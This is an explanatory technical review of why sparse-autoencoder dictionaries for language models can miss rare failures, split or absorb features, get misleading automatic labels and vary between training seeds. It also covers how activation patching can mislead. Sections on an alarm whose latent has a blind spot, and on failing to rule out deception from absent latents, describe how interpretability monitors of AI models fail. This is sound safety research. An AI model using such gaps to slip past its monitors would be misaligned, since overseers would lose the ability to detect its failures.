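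Templeton and colleagues estimated how common a concept must be for a dictionary to have a latent for it. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a concept had about an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For 73,728 live latents, that is about once in 74,000 tokens. The failure is about 14 times rarer, so the developer would need a dictionary with around a million live latents for an even chance of finding one for it. The rule comes from single-word concepts in one model, so it is only a rough guide for something like a missing button.

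More text of the same kind doesn't change the weighting. Lieberum and colleagues trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, enough for 4,000 to 16,000 examples, but the failure would still account for one token in a million. In ordinary web text, an agent's failures may be rarer still. Repeating the examples a thousand times in the training text would raise their weight about a thousandfold, but the developer must first have found the failure and collected examples of it, so this can't help with failures nobody has noticed.

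## Features that split or develop gaps when the dictionary changes

A developer whose dictionary has no latent for a rare failure can train a larger dictionary, but some of the old latents will split into narrower ones, and others will stop responding to cases they used to cover. An alert built on an old latent may then miss failures it used to catch.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for punctuation marks and another for French text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) uses punctuation to illustrate splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces the general latent with separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. In absorption, the general latent remains but has a gap. It is still active on commas and full stops but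 not on question marks, which activate a more specific latent instead. In composition, a single latent combines two properties that can occur separately, such as being a question mark and being in French.

| Arrangement | Latents active on a French comma | Latents active on a French question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | punctuation, French | punctuation, French |
| General and specific latents together | punctuation, comma, French | punctuation, question mark, French |
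| Splitting | comma, French | question mark, French |
| Absorption | punctuation, French | question mark, French |
| Composition | comma in French | question mark in French |

Let P be the set of all tokens with the general property, and let C be a subset of P. After splitting, several latents together cover P, but none covers all of it. After absorption, one latent covers P except for C, and another covers C. A composed latent covers the overlap between P and another set Q, where neither P nor Q contains the other.

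A dictionary can use up many latents on combinations of simpler features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information.

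Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that has one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect both can use the two latents together.

The boundary between two latents isn't always this clear. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a split incoherent if the boundary is arbitrary. For example, two latents might each be active on some mathematical terms, with no discernible reason why a term belongs to one and not the other. Inspecting latents one at a time misses this fault, because each latent's examples are all about mathematics. A researcher therefore takes two latents with similar directions, compares the passages that activate each of them, and judges whether the two sets correspond to meaningful sub-concepts.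 A classifier trained on these judgements then labels the remaining latents, so that the method can cover a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The judgements depend on what people recognise as a concept, and a boundary that looks arbitrary to them could still follow a distinction that the model uses.

### When a feature has to split

Some splits follow from geometry. Take a feature that fills a plane, so that its activations can point in any direction within it, and let the dictionary use only one latent for each input. With n evenly spaced directions, an activation midway between two neighbours is 180/n degrees from each. One latent can rebuild only the part of the activation that lies along its own direction. The error, as a share of the activation's length, is

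sin(π/n)

with the angle in radians. Four directions leave a worst error of 71 per cent, eight leave 38 per cent, and 16 leave 20 per cent. To get the error below 10 per cent, the dictionary needs 32 latents for this one feature, and to get it below 1 per cent it needs 315. If the dictionary can use two latents at a time, three directions 120 degrees apart rebuild every activation exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a feature with d dimensions and a dictionary that uses at most k latents for each input. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents N must satisfy

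N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where t is the length of the activations, ε is the largest error allowed, and C is a constant that depends on d, k and how widely the activations spread. For a plane and one latent the exponent is 1, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound by ten, in line with the rise from 32 to 315. For a three-dimensional feature and one latent, it multiplies the bound by 100. (The theorem also allows negative activations, which would halve the 32 to 16.)

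The theorem applies only when the feature's activations fill a continuous patch of directions with all d dimensions, and ε is small compared with the size of the patch. If a model stored the days of the week at exactly seven points on a ring, the theorem would not apply, and seven latents would reconstruct the points perfectly. The theorem also requires k to be less than d. Many dictionaries use dozens of latents per token, so two could well be available to represent a feature that fills a plane.

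The L1 penalty, which is applied to the sum of the latents' activations to encourage sparsity, favours splitting because one latent aligned with an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two that combine to rebuild it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when activations point equally in all directions and the penalty is not too large, adding a suitable direction to the dictionary lowers the loss, even if the existing directions can already rebuild every activation. They don't extend this result to TopK dictionaries. In Mistral-7B, which represents the months on a ring, they selected 77 latents that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of the months accounted for only 28 per cent of the total activation of the 77.

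A simpler cause of splitting is that most dictionaries allow only positive activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that a property with two opposite ends, such as male and female, then needs two latents. Their design keeps the activations with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign, so one latent can cover both ends.

### How a sparsity penalty silences a general latent

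Absorption doesn't require a feature with several dimensions. It can happen whenever one feature implies another, as being a question mark implies being a punctuation mark. Let p be the direction for punctuation and c the direction for question marks, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. A comma gives the activation p (ignoring any feature of its own), and a question mark gives x = p + c. The dictionary can rebuild x in two ways:

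- with separate latents along p and c, each active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2
- with one merged latent along (p + c)/√2, active at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41

Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the merged latent. The punctuation latent must then stay inactive on question marks, because it would otherwise add p a second time. With encoder weights of p − c, it scores 1 on a comma and 0 on a question mark.

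In a sample with 25 punctuation marks, five of them question marks, the total penalty is 30 with separate latents and 27.1 with the merged one. The general latent then no longer fires on question marks, a fifth of the punctuation. Training can also reach this state gradually, because a partial merge already lowers the penalty. If the question-mark latent takes over only half of p, the penalty on a question mark is 0.5 + √1.25 = 1.62, compared with 2 for separate latents. If every kind of punctuation mark eventually gets its own merged latent, the general latent never fires and the split is complete.

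A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but merging still frees one of its k places for another latent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that both designs favour absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a merged direction of any length, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1. These proofs show that absorption lowers the loss under their assumptions and for particular training objectives, so a different objective might avoid the problem.

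To test whether training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues trained small dictionaries on artificial data with four perpendicular features. One feature was present 25 per cent of the time, and the other three were each present 5 per cent of the time. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating exactly when that rare feature was present.

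Absorption was partial when the data was less tidy. When the common feature's strength varied, its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 with both features at full strength, and did not activate at all when the common feature's strength fell to 0.75. Some absorption remained even when the rare feature appeared without the common one 5 per cent of the time.

### The first-letter experiments

Real models rarely come with a list of their features, so Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a word, which is easy to label. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of another word, and recorded the activation at that word's token. For each letter, they trained a probe on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the matching latent in each of the public Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

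No dictionary matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases caught). Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and the reverse in dictionaries with many.

One dictionary at layer 3 shows why recall drops. Its latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the direction of the probe.

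Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. They measured Gemma's score for the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this measure by more than 6, while each of the other latents had an effect well below 0.5. When they first removed the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model's information that "short" starts with S therefore passed through a latent whose label would mention only the word "short".

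The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of cases the probe classifies correctly. A case counts as absorbed only if the probe is right, all the letter's latents are inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe has a clearly larger effect than the rest. In an invented example, if the probe correctly recognised 1,000 tokens starting with S and 80 met these conditions, the rate would be 8 per cent.

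Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including some they trained for small Qwen and Llama models. The rate varied widely between letters and was higher in dictionaries with more latents or fewer active at once, so a developer who trains a larger dictionary to catch rare failures will probably get more absorption. The measure probably understates the problem because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb together. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to a later token.

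Absorption may also make repairs less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another letter. In the best dictionaries this worked well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others.

### Latents that decompose into simpler ones

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one. A latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked if adding it improves the reconstruction, and duplicates something already there if the reconstruction gets worse. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

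Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's error was noticeably higher wherever that phrase appeared. A larger dictionary can therefore capture features that a smaller one misses. But many of the other latents were rearrangements of latents in the smallest dictionary, and some resembled several of those at once, as a latent composed of them would.

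To see what such latents consist of, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second dictionary had 2,304 meta-latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini had to pick a latent out of five from the descriptions of its meta-latents. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that larger dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones already contain.

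The meta-latents explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The Einstein latent may also match a single feature of the model whose direction happens to lie close to those for science and German, in which case the decomposition would look the same. Still, the results suggest that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

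### A monitor with a blind spot

Suppose a developer finds a latent that is active on 95 per cent of the steps where an agent tries to click a button that isn't there, and sets an alarm to go off whenever the latent is active. If the latent missed the other 5 per cent at random, ten of these failures on one website would almost certainly set off the alarm at least once. But if a more specific latent for car dealers' websites has absorbed that 5 per cent, the alarm will not go off on those websites however often the agent fails.

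Overall recall is 95 per cent in both cases. A test on 100 failures would show about five misses either way, and the developer would have to notice that the misses all came from car dealers. The latent's top passages won't help, since they contain only cases where it was active. A lower threshold might recover cases of partial absorption, but it would also cause more false alerts, and it can't recover cases where the latent is completely inactive.

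The developer might also need to retrain the dictionary, for example after an update to the model. Suppose the alarm was connected to latent 6510. Training starts from random weights, and nothing ties a feature to a particular number, so latent 6510 in the new dictionary will probably respond to something unrelated. The alarm would still run, but its alerts would no longer match its label.

The developer could reconnect the alarm to the new latent with the most similar direction. Leask and colleagues found that similar directions predicted similar activations well in GPT-2, with an R² of 0.87 for latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. This method can still miss a new gap. In the punctuation example, the general latent has the same direction p before and after absorption, and only its encoder weights change. The old and new latents would therefore match perfectly, even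 though the new one ignores question marks.

Comparing the two latents' activations on the same text would reveal the gap if the text contained enough absorbed cases. As another check, Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder weights and direction differ, though they caution that such a difference can have other causes. In the punctuation example, p − c and p have a cosine of only 0.71.

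### Designs that keep the general latent active

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka dictionaries, which arrange latents in nested groups. Training requires the first group to rebuild the activation on its own, the first two groups to rebuild it together, and so on. If the punctuation latent is in the first group and the question-mark latent is in the second, the first group has to rebuild question marks without the question-mark latent, so the punctuation latent has to stay active. Martin-Linares and Ling report that on SAEBench, a public set of tests for dictionaries, this design substantially reduces splitting, absorption and composition, with competitive reconstruction. Jin and colleagues instead list less accurate reconstruction as a drawback. Training also takes more computation, and latents in the same group can still be redundant or composed.

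*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a general one and lets it be active only when the general latent is, so the general latent has no gaps where its own specific latents are active. Training also requires each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation, so that the two latents have related meanings. Without this requirement, two latents can be active together by accident. In one of the paper's dictionaries, a latent for times of day and weekdays was also weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a political latent look like a special case of time.

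Cao and colleagues report that their dictionaries match or outperform TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries on tests of splitting, absorption and reconstruction. But if a general latent misses a case, none of the specific latents below it can activate, and any alarm that depends on them won't go off. Training also has to move specific latents to new parents to keep them from dying.

Jin and colleagues change the penalty instead. For each latent and its nearest neighbour in direction, they square each latent's activations, sum them over a batch of tokens, take the square root, and add the two results. For 25 punctuation marks, five of them question marks, this penalty is lower with separate latents (√25 + √5 = 7.24) than with full absorption (√20 + √10 = 7.63). The L1 penalty in the same example was lower with absorption, at 27.1 against 30. They also weight each pair by how similar the directions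 are, so that the penalty doesn't push unrelated latents together.

The guarantee holds only when absorption is above a certain level, one third in this example, because the unweighted sum does not rise with absorption below it. In their dictionaries, 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorbed pairs were above this level, and the rest showed only weak absorption. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

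For features with several dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with small groups of directions that switch on or off together. In Mistral-7B, one such group contained the whole ring of months. Their dictionaries showed less absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but reconstruction was less accurate on GPT-2. An alarm on a group could detect that a month was present, but identifying the month would require the activations within the group.

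None of these changes is designed to keep a latent the same from one training run to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling try to do this by training a Matryoshka dictionary repeatedly. After each run, they estimate how much each latent in the smallest group affects the model's prediction of the next token, and keep the fewest latents that together account for 90 per cent of the total effect. The next run holds the encoder weights of these latents fixed and trains everything else from scratch. After seven runs on Gemma-2-2B, they had a core of 197 latents, out of about 65,000, that had survived the last two selections. New dictionaries built around this core scored better than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on several SAEBench measures.

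An alarm tied to one of the 197 latents would at least keep the same encoder weights, but each run learns a new constant for the latent, and this affects when the latent becomes active. The method requires several complete training runs, and in the main version the 197 latents are exempt from the limit on how many can be active. It is also unlikely to preserve a latent for a rare failure, because Martin-Linares and Ling score each latent by a high percentile of its effect over a sample of tokens. At the 99th percentile, for example, a latent active on fewer than 1 per cent of the tokens scores zero.

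## Whether a dictionary's features are the model's own

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary's features are the model's own, because very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every activation in a plane, and they still can after a 60-degree rotation, even though each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one. If the model's own features were the original three directions, the rotated dictionary would contain none of them. So when a latent labelled "search box" becomes active just before a bad click, a developer can't conclude from accurate reconstruction that the model was representing a search box.

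Training a dictionary to be sparse doesn't guarantee in general that it will recover the model's own features. Sparsity helps if the model mostly uses one feature at a time, because a dictionary of those features then needs one latent where a dictionary of mixtures needs two, so training favours the first. But Korznikov and colleagues point to older mathematical results showing that finding a sparse dictionary is computationally intractable in general and, under weak conditions, has no unique solution. Readable labels aren't a guarantee either, since a direction that mixes two of the model's features may still respond to passages that are easy to describe.

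Several kinds of evidence would help:

- On artificial data with known features, the latents should match those features.
- On a real model, a trained dictionary should score much better than one with some of its parts fixed at random.
- Dictionaries trained separately on the same activations should contain the same latents.

Passing only one of these tests would not show that a dictionary's features are the model's own. For instance, dictionaries that kept the same random directions in every run would match perfectly across runs without having learned any of them.

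### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four dictionary designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect match to the features was possible.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which caps the number of active latents over a whole batch instead of on each input, closely matched only three of the 3,200 features. TopK's success on the same data shows that the features were recoverable, so the other three failed because of how they were designed or trained.

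In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million inputs to six in a hundred. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so this measure did not reflect the difference in recovery. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

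The test uses 100 dimensions, which makes recovery harder than in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features interfere with one another much more. But the test's features are independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlated features to be harder to recover. They repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial features are correlated, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained 80 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine between a feature and its nearest latent was only 0.32. For TopK, the figures were 90 per cent and 0.64.

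### Automatic labels and their scores

On real models, researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its latents have clear labels. There are too many latents to label by hand, and LLMs now do most of the work. Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, is a common choice. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record where the latent is active.
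2. Show some of those passages to an LLM, the explainer, and ask it for a short description of what they share.
3. Give the description to an LLM acting as scorer, along with a mixture of passages that do and don't activate the latent, and ask it to tell them apart.

The detection score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent when the mixture is even. A related test called fuzzing highlights tokens within the passages, and the task is to judge whether the latent is active on them.

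Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages makes broad labels look better than they are. Suppose a latent is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the scorer correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the active and the inactive passages, for a detection score of 90 per cent. Across the whole collection, the scorer would match the label to 90 active passages and 9,990 inactive ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the matched passages would activate the latent.

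Kim and colleagues also raise the problem that LLMs both write and score the explanations, with no correct answer to compare them with. A low score can mean that the latent has no coherent pattern or that the explainer missed one that exists. Their system compares three explainers on three metrics and flags cases for a person to check. Agreement between explainers is only a proxy for accuracy, since different LLMs may share biases.

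In a 2026 comparison of automated and human explanations, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary and judged that 19 failed. Seven labels did not fit the latent's range of activity well, and seven missed that the latent was mainly about what the model would write next. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One wrong label was "short substrings", for a latent that responded to tokens ending in "u".

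They then compared Delphi with an LLM agent that could run experiments on the latents, and with human interpretability researchers who could test prompts and steer the model. On 27 latents, the detection scores were 85 per cent for Delphi, 81 per cent for the agent and 58 per cent for the humans. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scorer penalises careful explanations. For one latent, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent, while a human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent. The humans had looked at weaker activations, which are noisier and far more numerous than the strongest ones, and the scorer did not reliably apply the qualifications in their descriptions.

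The human explanations were written to meet the team's own standards, so the experiment doesn't prove they were more accurate. The results for latents tied to the model's output are more worrying for a developer. These made up about 15 per cent of the latents examined, and the automated methods described them by their inputs. For one of them, a researcher's explanation that it anticipates a word related to applications scored 55 per cent, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 per cent. A latent that makes "Search" more likely as the next word could easily get a label that describes its input instead of this effect.

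### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual metrics by training three kinds of deliberately handicapped dictionary on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
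- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so training can adjust only the directions and the thresholds for activity.

They compared these baselines with fully trained dictionaries on labels and on two other tests. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well that latent alone predicts the concept. Causal editing copies selected latent values from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the scores for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

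| Test | Fully trained | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores come from more than one baseline. The probing score is from a baseline with a frozen decoder, and the editing score is from one with a soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. Across both models and several designs, the fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The metrics therefore show some benefit from training, but it is often small.

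The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A soft-frozen direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter minimum of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature. Editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so most of the performance did not depend on the looser minimum. But in both decoder baselines, the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, trains freely. A latent may therefore have learned to respond to a real property and be labelled correctly, even though its direction is mostly random. With random encoder weights, only about 30 per cent of latents had label scores above 0.7.

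If a dictionary with largely random directions can score 0.87, a score of 0.90 can't establish whether a dictionary has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against the dictionaries themselves.

### An audit of the benchmark

Many of these metrics belong to SAEBench, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited in three ways.

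The first was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds. Label scores varied by about 0.5 per cent of their average, while one setting of a test called targeted probe perturbation (TPP) varied by 23 per cent. TPP removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of the other classes survives. For single-latent probing, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different, slightly more than the gap of 0.03 in the table above. (Korznikov and colleagues averaged their probing scores over three seeds, which reduces the noise.)

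Chanin also tracked the scores during training, when a good metric should generally rise. TPP fell at some settings, and so did spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier. Among four similar Matryoshka dictionaries, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

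For the last check, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on artificial data with 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well their directions matched those features. On tests for single features, sparse probing scores had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 with the true match, where 1 means an identical ranking. For TPP at its usual setting, the correlation was about zero. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises researchers to stop using TPP and SCR and recommends a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

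The probing result is compatible with the strong performance of the random baselines, because a metric can rank trained dictionaries roughly in the right order and still give a high score to one that has recovered few features. In Chanin's test, almost every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, although the average cosine similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test could not evaluate label scores or causal editing, because they need real text or a real language model.

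### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using directions. They counted a pair as shared only if it appeared in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

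In dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of latents were shared between training runs. The figure was 42 per cent in smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M, where about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of nine runs. Some of the unshared latents had clear labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A developer who retrains a dictionary may therefore find no suitable replacement for the latent that the old alarm relied on.

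Small dictionaries can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of 15 latents with five seeds and matched 93.3 per cent of the latents on average. Fifteen latents may be enough for broad kinds of reasoning step, but would be very unlikely to isolate one agent's habit of clicking buttons that aren't there. Stability also depends on the dictionary's design. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same, but in its tests the ReLU dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately.

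Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 to find out what changes between runs. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

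The unstable latents also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run but point in different directions within it, like the three directions that can turn within a plane. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 features in a shared plane. Latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly every run for the other 80. Ambiguity within a region is therefore a plausible cause of instability in real models, though the team doesn't claim that it explains every case.

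Measuring stability also revealed a failure that label scores missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but few latents were stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction. A stable latent can still be misleading if every run favours the same absorption and so has the same gap.

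### Debugging tasks that need the model's own features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as one of many possible "pragmatically useful decomposition[s]" of the activations, rather than a full list of the features the model uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports that, for networks that solve physics equations, dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35. However, the measured localisation of causal effects was stable across separately trained networks.

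Some debugging tasks don't require a dictionary's latents to be the model's own features. An alarm for invalid clicks needs a latent that is active on the bad steps and inactive on the good ones. The developer can measure its error rates on new trajectories, and those rates are the same whether or not the latent is one of the model's own features. The same applies to a steering direction that corrects invalid clicks without spoiling valid ones. Developers can also use a dictionary to find possible causes to test by other means, in which case a wrong candidate only wastes time.

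Identifying the cause of a failure is harder. If a developer traces the bad click to a latent for search boxes in one dictionary and to a latent for online forms in another, equally accurate one, they can't name either as the model's reason for the click. Both latents might still lie in the same region of activation space, and intervening on that whole region would give better evidence than intervening on one latent. This overlap wouldn't show that either dictionary's features are unique, and finding it requires comparing at least two dictionaries.

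A dictionary must be most reliable when it is used to show that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. A developer who finds no active latent for deception can rule out deception only if the dictionary would have contained such a latent and the latent would have been active. Rare features are the least likely to meet this condition, and in GPT-2 the unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Unstable latents have little effect on predictions on average, but one of them could be important only at the step where the agent fails.

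Training several dictionaries reduces the risk of relying on a feature that one run produced by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each of their dictionaries, so five runs for a single layer of a small model would take about 60 hours. Selecting for stability also discards latents that appear in only one run, which may include the latent for a rare failure.

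## Activation patching and components that interact

To show that a component of a model, such as a neuron, a dictionary latent or a whole layer, caused a bad click, a developer has to change that component and see whether the click changes. Activation patching does this by copying in an activation from another run. But the measured effect also depends on what the rest of the model is computing, so two sound experiments on the same component can give opposite results.

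### Noising and denoising

Activation patching is a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*). In the car dealer example, the researcher pasted an activation from the clean run ("Shop") into the corrupted run ("Search"), which is called denoising. Pasting a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising.

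Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in the denoising direction tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the noising direction tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it.

Suppose components A and B both have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and an output of 1 means the correct click. If either component alone is enough (OR), noising A has no effect, because B is still 1, but denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1. If the output needs both components (AND), noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, but denoising A has no effect, because B is still 0.

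| How the output depends on A and B | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| Both needed (AND) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects. It also means that a developer can't read the effects as each component's share of the total effect. In the OR case, noising either component alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although corrupting both would break the click. In the AND case, noising either one produces the whole effect, so the scores add up to 2 for an output that changed by 1.

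*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. The AND case is a counterexample, because the output depends on information in A, yet denoising A alone doesn't change it.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how this can happen with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the copying component, the word "Peace" and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything before it. A successful denoising patch can therefore restore the behaviour without revealing the earlier steps.

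### Where the interaction comes from

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that for any component

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Let Y(clean, corrupted) be the output when the component has its clean activation and the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt. The interaction is then

Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

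The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR case and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND case. The equation is an algebraic identity, so a more careful experiment can't make the two effects equal when the interaction isn't zero.

In a transformer, information can always bypass a component through the residual stream. A later layer receives the sum of the component's contribution m and the bypassing information b, and one nonlinear step can turn that sum into an AND or an OR. If m and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(m + b − 1) computes an AND, while a response that levels off once the sum reaches 1 computes an OR.

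The interaction is zero if the component has the same activation on both prompts, or if everything that bypasses it is the same on both. It is also zero if the later layers simply add the two effects, as a linear function does. Otherwise, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that its size is at most

‖change in component‖ × ‖change in bypass‖ × maximum curvature

where the curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. If the later computation squares the sum m + b, changing both from 0 to 1 gives an interaction of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Changing both from 0 to 0.5 gives 0.5, a quarter as much. Similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions.

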